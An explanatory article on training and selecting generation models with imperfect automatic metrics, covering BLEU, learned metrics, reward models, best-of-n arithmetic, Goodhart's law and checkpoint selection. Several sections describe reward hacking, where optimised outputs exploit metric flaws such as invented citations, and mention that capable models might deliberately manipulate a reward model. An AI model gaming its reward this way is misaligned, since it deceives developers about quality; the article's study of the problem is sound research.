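# Training and Selecting Generation Models with an Imperfect Automatic Metric

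## How automatic scores enter the building of a generation model

A generation model is a program that produces new content, such as a translation, a summary, an answer to a question or a picture. Its developers have to judge the content from each version of the model, each setting and often each single output, which is more than people can review. So they use an automatic metric, a program or model that scores output without a person judging it. The metric is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for true quality, which usually means the verdict of careful human raters.

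Developers use automatic scores to evaluate finished models, and also to decide what a model learns from, when to stop training it and which of its outputs reach the user. In these other uses, an error in the metric can become a flaw in the model as well as mislead people who read the scores, and the same metric will not detect that flaw.

### Why generated output is hard to score

A program can check a spam filter's answer against a label, but a translation has no single correct answer to check against. "The committee approved the budget on Friday" and "On Friday the committee passed the budget" can both be good translations of the same sentence, and a longer passage has more acceptable versions than anyone could write down. Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI*, link the difficulty of evaluation to the very high-dimensional spaces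 in which generative models produce their outputs. They add that scores on popular benchmarks cannot be the only measure of success, because they often miss biases and failures on unusual inputs.

The usual workaround is to have the metric compare the model's output with a reference written by a human. But the reference is only one of many good answers, so the metric gives low scores to good outputs that are very different from it and high scores to bad outputs that are similar to it.

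### The main kinds of metric

The oldest metrics still in wide use count shared words. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced for translation in 2002, has this formula:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four. A word is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output.

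If the reference is "The committee approved the budget on Friday" and the output is "The committee approved the budget on Monday", the lengths match, so BP is 1. The four shares are 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. Their product is 3/7, and its fourth root is 0.81, a very high BLEU score for a translation that gives the wrong day. A correct alternative, "On Friday the committee passed the budget", shares six of its seven words and three of its six word pairs with the reference, but no three-word sequence, so p₃ and the whole score are zero. Such zeros are rare over a whole test set, where BLEU pools the counts, and software smooths them for single sentences, but the incorrect translation still scores higher than the correct one. ROUGE, the counterpart for summaries, measures how much of the reference recurs in the output, and on single words it gives both sentences 6/7.

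Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and it needs no reference. Lower is better. If the model gave four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the inverse of its fourth root, which is 4. This is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely words each time. Developers track a model's progress by computing perplexity on human text that they kept out of training. Perplexity is a weak measure of the quality of generated text because a fluent false statement is easy to predict. One team tried a related metric, the average likelihood of a translation's words under a language model, at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests metrics every year. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the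 main results for ranking whole systems, this metric came below a control metric that uses only the source text and ignores the translation.

Learned metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. COMET starts from a multilingual language model and adds a component that outputs a single number (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). It learns from translations, each with its source, a reference and a human score. A second version leaves out the reference and scores the translation against the source alone, a task known as quality estimation. BLEURT compares the translation with its reference. MetricX-25 is trained in a similar way, but it uses a larger language model, Gemma 3 12B, and human ratings from 2015 to 2023.

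Learned metrics can score a correct paraphrase highly, which BLEU often cannot, but gaps in their training data carry over into their scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that a real English–German system averaged 0.837 on COMET, while a file of empty lines, which the rating guidelines would score 0, averaged 0.335. Translations into Russian scored 0.853, and replacing them with Ukrainian translations of the same English sentences lowered the score only to 0.797. When the researchers retrained COMET without the lowest-rated quarter of its English–German examples, its average score for the same German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

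A reward model is a learned metric for more general text. People compare two answers to the same request, and developers train the model to give the preferred answer the higher number. In the usual formulation the difference between the two numbers sets the predicted probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Scores of 2 and 1 thus correspond to a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer. The name "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning, where the reward is the number that training pushes a model to increase. Developers can also skip the special training and prompt a general-purpose language model for a grade. A model used this way is called a language-model judge.

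### Testing a metric against people

Metrics need to be evaluated too, and machine translation researchers have long done this. WMT's organisers gather translations of the same texts from many systems, pay people to rate them, and check how well each metric agrees with the ratings. Under one rating protocol, annotators mark every error, and translations lose one point for each minor error and five for each major one. Under another, annotators mark the errors and then use a slider to give a score from 0 to 100. Human ratings remained the gold standard at WMT26 (2026).

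Researchers measure agreement between metric and human scores at two levels. For system-level correlation, they average each system's human scores and metric scores over all inputs, then correlate the two sets of averages. For sample-level correlation (translation researchers say "segment-level"), they can correlate the two scores across the systems' outputs for each input, then average the correlations over inputs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, computed both on the same English–German data from WMT 2022, with 14 systems and 1,315 inputs.

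| Metric | System-level correlation | Sample-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX (XXL, 2020 ratings) | 0.953 | 0.460 |
| COMET-22 | 0.922 | 0.446 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.895 | 0.392 |
| BLEU | 0.685 | 0.203 |

Averaging explains most of the gap. Suppose one system's translations are truly one point better than another's on a 100-point scale, and the metric's error on any single translation has a standard deviation of ten points. The metric then ranks the better translation first about 53% of the time on a single sentence. When scores are averaged over 1,315 sentences, the random error shrinks by a factor of about 36 (the square root of 1,315), and the metric ranks the two systems correctly more than 99% of the time.

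Averaging scores over many sentences cancels random errors, but not a consistent bias towards one system's style. Gao and colleagues used scores from GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a grade, to build 95% confidence intervals for the differences between pairs of systems. The intervals were very narrow and contained the real difference in human scores only about 30% of the time.

High system-level correlations can also rest on few data points. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) used WMT 2023 data, which has 12 to 15 systems per language pair, compared with 557 to 1,976 segments. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) reports perfect system-level correlation for most metrics in Indian languages, including BLEU. But for each task, its table contains only the values 1.00, 0.33 and −0.33.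 A ranking of just three systems would produce this pattern, so these correlations are weak evidence that a metric is reliable.

At WMT25, GPT-4.1 ranked first among metrics at ordering whole systems but 18th at ordering translations of the same passage, where chrF, a 2015 metric that counts shared character sequences, came second. Lavie and colleagues call the strength of such simple metrics surprising and do not claim to have explained it. A year later, language models led at both levels. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reprints WMT26 results in which Gemini 3.6 Flash, the top-ranked official entry, reached 0.924 at the system level and 0.736 at the sample level, against 0.862 and 0.610 for COMET-22. WMT's measures differ between levels and changed between the years, so scores can be compared only within the same level and year. The 0.736 is a correlation between the metric's score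 differences and the raters', which means Gemini accounted for roughly half (0.736² ≈ 0.54) of the variation in how much better or worse raters judged one translation than another.

Some of the rest is disagreement among people. The same team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of their scores for a single translation averaged 15.6 points out of 100, so even a perfect metric could not match every annotator.

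Results also vary with the material being translated. On 60 translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) found a correlation with human scores of 0.60 for COMET and 0.32 for BLEURT, though the exact order is uncertain with so few texts. Metrics can also disagree with each other. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compares GPT-4.1's grades with those of xCOMET, a larger relative of COMET, paragraph by paragraph. The correlation was 0.573 for Czech–Ukrainian and −0.008 for English–Bhojpuri, so the developer of a Bhojpuri system would pick quite different outputs depending on which of the two metrics they used.

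### Where scores act on a model

In the order in which a developer meets them, these are the points at which a score comes in:

1. Filtering training data. The developer scores candidate examples and discards those below a threshold, so the model never learns from them.
2. Choosing settings. The developer trains or runs several versions, with different learning rates, say, or different mixtures of data, and keeps the one with the best score. This is a form of model selection.
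3. Early stopping. The developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model at successive moments of training), scores each, and ends training when the score stops improving.
4. The training objective. The score itself becomes the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise it.
5. Choosing among outputs. The finished model generates several outputs and a metric picks one. Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest score; minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the one that a metric finds most similar on average to the rest.
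6. Final evaluation. The developer scores the finished system and publishes the number.

Filtering, early stopping and the training objective all change the model's weights. So does the choice of settings, except for those that only control how a trained model generates, such as the amount of randomness. Choosing among outputs changes what the user receives but not the weights. Final evaluation only measures the model, unless someone acts on the result. A developer who runs ten models through the final test and releases the one with the best score is also using the test for selection.

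The two levels of correlation matter for different uses on this list. Choosing settings and checkpoints means comparing averages over a test set, so the system-level correlation is the relevant one, at least when the candidates differ as much as the systems in WMT's tests did. Filtering, choosing among outputs and, mostly, rewards depend on scores for single examples, so the relevant correlation for COMET-22 is 0.446 rather than its system-level 0.922.

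### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist then advising the Bank of England, described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Statistical relations between the money supply and interest rates had broken down once officials based policy on them. Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Later writers have split Goodhart's law into four variants, according to how the measure and the goal diverge. For a generation model, the regularity is the metric's correlation with human ratings, and the pressure comes from every use of the score that changes the model or its outputs.

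Developers had tuned some of the translation systems competing at WMT25 on automatic metrics, which probably lowered those metrics' agreement with human judgements. Lavie and colleagues recomputed each metric's system-level agreement using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU, which few developers now optimise, barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. The excluded systems may differ from the others in more ways than tuning, but most of the large gains were in COMET and related metrics, which developers are most likely to tune on, and that pattern is hard to explain without tuning. The organisers warn developers against comparing versions of a system with any metric used in training it.

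## Why picking the highest score overstates quality

The output with the highest score usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the metric overrated it. So even a metric that is right on average tends to overstate that output's quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item wins it and overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as an instance of it.

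Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, give an example with three options that are each worth exactly zero. The estimate of each option's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

### The arithmetic of best-of-n

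Candidates usually do differ in quality, and then selection brings a real gain as well as an illusory one. A simple model separates the two:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, where quality is measured relative to the average output. Let σ be the standard deviation of quality among the candidates and ρ the correlation between score and quality.

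1. Because quality and error are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the score. Quality's share of that variance is ρ², so the standard deviation of the scores is σ/ρ.
2. Let m_n be the average value of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of n scores then averages (σ/ρ) × m_n.
3. An output with score s has an expected quality of ρ² × s, and the rest of s is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula for reward models. On their reading, the effort of selection divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances.
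4. The expected quality of the top-scored output is therefore ρ² × (σ/ρ) × m_n.

This gives

real gain = ρ × σ × m_n

apparent gain = σ × m_n / ρ

and the apparent gain is 1/ρ² times the real one. For five candidates, m_5 is about 1.16. If quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the results are:

| Metric's correlation with quality | Apparent gain (points) | Real gain (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
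| 0.3 | 38.8 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.8 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 (perfect) | 11.6 | 11.6 | 1 |

The worst metric produces the largest apparent gain from selection because its errors spread the scores out. A developer who chose the metric whose score rose most would therefore choose the worst one.

Developers often test reward models on pairs of answers instead of computing a correlation. In this model, a metric with ρ = 0.3 orders a random pair correctly 60% of the time, and one with ρ = 0.8 does so 80% of the time. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate this accuracy to the quality that developers lose by optimising an imperfect reward model.

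Each additional candidate helps less than the one before. m_n is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. A developer using a metric with ρ = 0.3 would need about 600 candidates to match the result of using five candidates and a metric with ρ = 0.8.

The relevant ρ is the correlation between score and quality among the candidates being compared, which can be much lower than a published figure. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 0.71 and best-of-5 raises quality by 8.2 points on average. But five answers from one model to one request probably differ less in quality than the outputs of many different systems. If the standard deviation of quality is only 5 points and the error stays the same, ρ drops to 0.45 and the gain to 2.6 points.

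A developer who knows ρ can correct the reported gain by multiplying it by ρ². *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat because one can "just use Bayes!" The correction makes the reported gain accurate but doesn't improve the choice, since the order of the candidates stays the same. Learned metrics may already include part of this correction, because a model trained to predict human ratings does best by predicting values near the average when the evidence is weak. Their scores would then overstate the gain by a factor of less than 1/ρ².

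### Measured overstatement

The same arithmetic applies when developers select whole systems by their test scores. The error then includes luck in which test items they used.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on 600 other items by 13 to 20 points when the small set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In a separate check with 16 items, the winning rewrites' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking it by an estimated factor, much like the ρ² correction, brought the average within 0.6 points of the true value.

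Public leaderboards have a milder version of the problem. SWE-bench Verified ranks AI systems on 500 software engineering tasks, and two entries out of 173 shared first place with 79.2%. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that selection inflated that score by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, their correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They tested the correction by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error for the top model from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

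### Why random error alone does not make selection harmful

In the normal model, ρ × σ × m_n rises with every extra candidate. Random error reduces the gain, so a metric with ρ = 0.3 delivers only 30% of what a perfect metric would, but the chosen output is still better on average than a random one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton note that if random error were the only kind, true quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so some other kind of error must have been present.

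Correlation is a poor guide to whether selecting outputs by score improves quality. Under normal distributions, a metric that has a correlation of 0.8 with quality over all outputs has a correlation of only 0.38 among the top-scoring 1%, because those outputs have similar scores and much of the remaining difference between them is error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that under normal distributions the correlation shrinks towards zero as the score threshold rises, while expected quality keeps growing. They call this case benign. The result holds even if quality and error are correlated, as long as quality varies more than error.

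The comparison so far has been with a random output from the same pool. When a developer already has a good version and wants a better one, picking the highest score can make the system worse. Suppose a proposed change makes the system worse by e, and the test has a random error with standard deviation e. The change still has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. With four such proposals and independent errors, the chance that at least one looks like an improvement is 50%. Hu and Tang show that a program that faces only harmful proposals and draws fresh test items for each round will get steadily worse while recording a gain each time it accepts one. In their experiments, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements.

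### What makes quality fall

For quality to rise and then fall as n grows, the very highest scores have to come more and more from bad outputs. This can happen if bad outputs have lower scores on average but more variable ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with right and wrong answers. If both groups' scores are normal, the top wrong answer catches up with the top right answer at roughly

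n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_right)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores. If the standard deviations differ by 1 point and the means by 3, n* is about 90. If the means differ by 4, it is about 3,000. So a modest improvement in a metric can greatly extend how much selection it tolerates. The researchers scored 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems with several reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones, so the conditions for a fall are common in practice.

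The highest score can also mislead when the metric's error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error largely determines whether further optimisation is useful, useless or harmful. With a heavy tail, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. If the error is independent of quality, selection stops helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mostly on bad outputs, so selection drives expected quality towards its minimum.

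### A worked example with a rare flaw

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs contain a flaw that raises their metric scores, such as a convincing but invented citation. The quality of these outputs is 20 points below the average of the others, but their scores are 50 points above it, so the metric overrates them by 70 points. The other outputs follow the normal model with ρ = 0.8 and σ = 10, so their scores have a standard deviation of 12.5 points. A flawed output therefore scores four standard deviations above their average and almost always has the highest score if it is in the pool. The chance that a pool of n outputs contains at least one flawed output is 1 − 0.99^n.

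| Candidates (n) | Chance of a flawed output in the pool | Average score of the chosen output | Average quality of the chosen output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 22.2 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 18% | 28.2 | 8.6 |
| 50 | 39% | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 43.2 | −5.3 |

The score keeps rising down the table, but quality peaks at around a dozen candidates and eventually falls below that of an unselected output. The metric is fairly safe to use with five candidates, although selection raises the share of users who receive a flawed answer from one in 100 to one in 20.

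Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. If the developer checks the metric on 100 random outputs, there is a 37% chance that none has the flaw. Even with flawed outputs included, the metric's correlation with quality is 0.66, which is higher than MetricX's sample-level correlation of 0.46 on WMT 2022 data.

Khalaf and colleagues classify the possible curves for best-of-n into four patterns: quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state that the curve can never turn more than once, but this requires average quality to turn at most once as the score increases. Suppose outputs are good only if they score between the 40th and 60th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.5th. Best-of-n then returns a good output 21% of the time with two candidates, 5% with ten, 24% with 100 and less than 1% with 1,000. So a developer who sees quality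 fall at one value of n can't be sure it will keep falling.

### Random error, consistent bias and rare flaws

Random error differs unpredictably from one output to the next. In best-of-n it reduces the gain without reversing it.

A consistent bias favours the same trait every time. If a reward model adds a point for every extra 50 words, selection favours longer answers unless all candidates are equally long. If this bonus and quality are unrelated and account for equal shares of the variance in scores, selection raises both by the same number of points.

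If only 1% of outputs exploit a flaw in the metric, the flaw has almost no effect on average scores or under light selection, but under heavy selection most of the chosen outputs exploit it. Training a model on the score can be worse than best-of-n, because each successful exploit makes the model more likely to exploit the flaw again, which raises the share of such outputs above 1%.

Random error, bias and rare flaws each call for a different check. The metric's correlation with human ratings mainly measures random error. To find a bias, developers have to compare metric and human scores separately for long and short answers, or for whatever trait they suspect. To find rare flaws, it is best to look at the highest-scored outputs from a very large pool, because a random sample hardly ever includes those outputs.

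### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the four variants of the law, which often occur together.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law comes from random error in the metric, so the highest-scoring of five translations is usually a little worse than its score indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

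In the extremal variant, selection pushes outputs into a range where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of a reward model whose training data always favoured longer answers. It may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where extra text helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Embedded Agency* likens the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

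The causal variant arises when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words. Choosing the longest of several ordinary answers would then tend to find an informative one, but training a model to write longer answers could just produce padding.

The adversarial variant involves another party with different goals. If the owner of a spam website learns how a data filter scores writing, they can write pages that pass it, and the developer will train on them. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases in which the person in charge creates the conflicting goal by offering a reward. Reinforcement learning resembles this, since the developer rewards the model for the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model,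 and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what Goodhart was describing. The second objection has some merit. In the normal model, an output with score s has an expected quality of ρ² × s both before and after selection, so selection does not change the relation between score and expected quality. The monetary relations Goodhart described broke down because officials acted on them, which is closer to the causal and adversarial variants.

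### Whether any imperfect metric is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an imperfect proxy never misleads. They call a proxy hackable if one policy can have a higher expected proxy score than another but a lower true value. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probability of writing each possible output. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy score can never lower true quality.

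In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here only if their combined value is no greater than that of each room still counted.

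Their main theorem is much more restrictive. If the policies being compared include an open set, meaning that every probability can shift slightly in any direction, then an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as true quality does, or at least one of the two must rate them all equally. Considering only policies with nearly the best score, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid this result.

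Suppose a model can give three answers, whose true qualities are 2, 1 and 0. A metric scores the first two answers 1 and the third 0, so it never ranks a worse answer above a better one. But a model that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has an average quality of 1.2 and an average score of 0.6. A model that always gives the middle answer has a lower quality, 1, but a higher score, also 1. Training on this metric could therefore replace the better model with the worse one.

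By contrast, a finite set of policies, such as a list of saved checkpoints, always has some unhackable proxy that is informative without matching the true ranking, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated this theorem without the condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds as a correction. Visit counts record how often each policy takes each action in each situation. The counts for two policies always lie on a line, so the guarantee needs at least three policies. It also gives a developer no way to recognise such a proxy without already knowing a good deal about true quality.

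The theorems assume finitely many situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current ones. A real language model has far fewer adjustable weights than possible partial texts, so it cannot shift every probability independently, and the main theorem does not strictly apply to it. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues show by example that either outcome is possible.

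They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked, since their definition counts any reversed pair, even one that would never come up in training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. For a proxy that correlates with true quality under a base policy, such as the model before optimisation, it counts reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves true quality below that of the base policy. By this standard, choosing the best of 100 in the rare-flaw example is reward hacking, but choosing the best of 50 is not, even though choosing the best of 10 would give better answers.

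## Choosing settings and checkpoints by a weak metric

A developer who uses a metric only to choose among a few trained models optimizes for it far less than one who trains on it directly. The models already exist, so the worst a bad metric can do is lead the developer to choose the wrong one. Zhou and Xu (2020), in *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation*, measured how often that happens in tasks with many acceptable answers and how much quality is lost.

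### Zhou and Xu's experiment

They trained models for two tasks. For the first, writing a story from a short prompt, they used WritingPrompts, a set of 303,358 stories from an online forum. For the second, replying to a line of everyday conversation, they used about 13,000 dialogues from DailyDialog. Each model was a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional network, or a transformer, the design behind current language models.

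Zhou and Xu then used five metrics to choose among versions of these models: BLEU, perplexity, ADEM, an adversarial evaluator and their own comparative evaluator. ADEM is a model trained to predict human scores for a reply from the conversation and a reference reply. The adversarial evaluator is trained to tell human text from machine text, and it gives high scores to output that looks human.

Zhou and Xu did ten runs of hyperparameter search (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and ten of early stopping. In each run, they used every metric to pick one version of the model and kept everything else fixed. Twenty graduate students scored 20 outputs from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the version with the highest average counted as the best. Zhou and Xu recorded how often each metric led them to pick that version, and the average human score of the versions picked with each metric.

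### How the comparative evaluator works

The comparative evaluator compares two outputs instead of scoring one alone. People seem to find comparing easier too. The annotators' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 when they compared outputs and 0.53 when they scored them one at a time.

1. The researchers started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained it to read a prompt with two outputs and to classify the first as better, worse or tied.
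2. The first training examples, which they call strong supervision, came from a simple assumption. A human text beats a machine text, while two human texts tie, and so do two texts from the same checkpoint. A hundred texts of each kind give 19,900 pairs.
3. Those pairs never show one machine text beating another, which is the comparison the evaluator has to make in use. So the researchers added weak supervision: pairs from two checkpoints of one model, with the later checkpoint's text labelled as better. The checkpoints had to be at least 10% of the training run apart, and pairs from near the end were left out because quality may have stopped improving by then.
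4. They then trained the classifier on the annotators' judgements of 40 further outputs.
5. To rank whole models, they used Glicko2, a rating system for games such as chess. A program picks two models at random, gives both the same prompt and has the classifier judge the outputs. The winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down. After a tie, the lower-rated model gains a small fraction (a tenth, for example) of what a win would have earned it. The games continue until the order is stable.

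Running a full tournament at every checkpoint would be slow, so for early stopping the researchers compared outputs from the newest checkpoint with outputs from the previous few, using about 1,000 pairs. They stopped training after five checks in a row in which the newest checkpoint lost more often than it won.

### Results

The last two columns give each metric's system-level correlation with human scores.

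| Metric | Best settings found (of 10) | Mean human score | Best stopping point found (of 10) | Mean human score | Correlation, stories | Correlation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative evaluator | 8 | 3.14 | 9 | 3.41 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| ADEM | 5 | 3.03 | 6 | 3.29 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial evaluator | 4 | 2.92 | 4 | 3.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 2 | 2.75 | 3 | 3.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
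| Perplexity | 3 | 2.77 | 3 | 3.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Picking at random would find the best version 20 to 25% of the time. This is a range because the paper mentions five candidate settings in one place and four in another. BLEU and perplexity therefore did about as well as chance. The versions BLEU picked scored 0.39 points lower than the comparative evaluator's picks in hyperparameter search and 0.26 points lower in early stopping, although the architectures, data and training objective were the same.

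The correlations are consistent with this. BLEU's correlation on stories was 0.10, so in the normal model, selecting by BLEU would give about a tenth of the gain from selecting by a perfect metric. On single outputs, BLEU and perplexity had even lower correlations, at most 0.06, while the comparative evaluator reached 0.39 for stories and 0.47 for dialogue.

### How strong the evidence is

Ten runs is a small sample. A Fisher test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large between two counts, gives p of about 0.02 for the comparative evaluator's 8 against BLEU's 2, 0.07 against perplexity's 3, and 0.35 against ADEM's 5. The order of the learned metrics is therefore uncertain. The test is only a rough guide, because it treats the selections as independent when those for all five metrics were made from the same candidates.

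It is much clearer that the comparative evaluator beats chance, because picking at random from four options would find the best one at least 8 times in 10 in only about one of every 2,400 experiments. BLEU could still be somewhat better than chance, because a metric that finds the best version 40% of the time would match BLEU's 5 in 20, or do worse, about 13% of the time.

The human judgment of which version was best is also noisy. Suppose the scores for one model's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 point. With 20 outputs each, two versions that truly differ by 0.2 points would be ranked in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The mean scores in the table are less noisy than the win counts, because each covers ten picks and 200 outputs.

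Given this noise, the comparative evaluator's 17 correct picks out of 20 look a little lucky. If scores are normally distributed, a metric with a correlation of 0.78 picks the better of two options 79% of the time, and it should do worse with four or five. The evaluator also had an advantage over BLEU and perplexity because it was trained on judgements by the same annotators who later decided which version was best. Without those judgements, its correlation on dialogue fell from 0.78 to 0.61, and Zhou and Xu did not repeat the selection test with this weaker evaluator.

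Using the classifier for early stopping may end training too late. Its weak supervision always labeled the later checkpoint as better, and the stopping rule uses it to compare very similar pairs. The classifier isn't given the order of the checkpoints, but it may have learned to reward traits that simply grow with training. Human scores agreed with its choice in nine of ten runs, which is evidence against a severe bias unless the best checkpoints were usually late ones anyway. The paper doesn't compare the classifier's choices with the last checkpoint of each run, which would have helped to settle this.

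### Validation loss and the last checkpoint

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, made that comparison with newer models. They studied 75 fine-tuning runs, each of which trained an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples. The models had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most runs used mathematics problems, and each produced 10 to 31 checkpoints. They measured true quality by accuracy on test questions with known answers.

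Developers often choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts correct answers held out of training. Perplexity rises and falls with this loss, so it selects the same checkpoint. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final checkpoint, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 1.32.

Choosing a checkpoint by the accuracy of its generated answers worked about 0.7 points better than choosing by loss, but only about as well as using the last checkpoint. In 60 of the mathematics runs, the difference from the last checkpoint was 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Much of the best checkpoint's apparent advantage was luck. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

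When the validation set grew from 32 examples to about 300, the checkpoints chosen by accuracy improved by 0.32 points, while those chosen by loss improved by 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. One would expect this if accuracy is a noisy measure of the intended quality, while loss fairly precisely measures something else.

One likely reason is overconfidence. Suppose two checkpoints answer yes-or-no questions. The first is right 70% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7. The second is right 80% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. The first has a perplexity of 1.84 and the second 2.53, because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. Choosing the checkpoint with lower perplexity therefore keeps the less accurate one. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show mathematically, in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell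 Right from Wrong*, that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy is also sufficiently higher. A developer who needs reliable probabilities might well prefer the first checkpoint despite its lower accuracy.

Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss can hurt performance more when a model acts over several steps. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes models that learned to answer research questions by imitating a stronger model. In 10 of 11 runs, validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the training data, but the best checkpoint for completing tasks always came from the third pass or later. Choosing by loss, or stopping when it rose, would have lowered task success by 2.1 to 6.7 points. In *AdaTutor* (2026), which trains a model to tutor students in mathematics, the checkpoint with the lowest loss led to 88.55% accuracy after five turns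 of tutoring, and the checkpoint chosen by that accuracy led to 91.92%. Both comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of the better checkpoint, because the researchers chose it by the same score they report.

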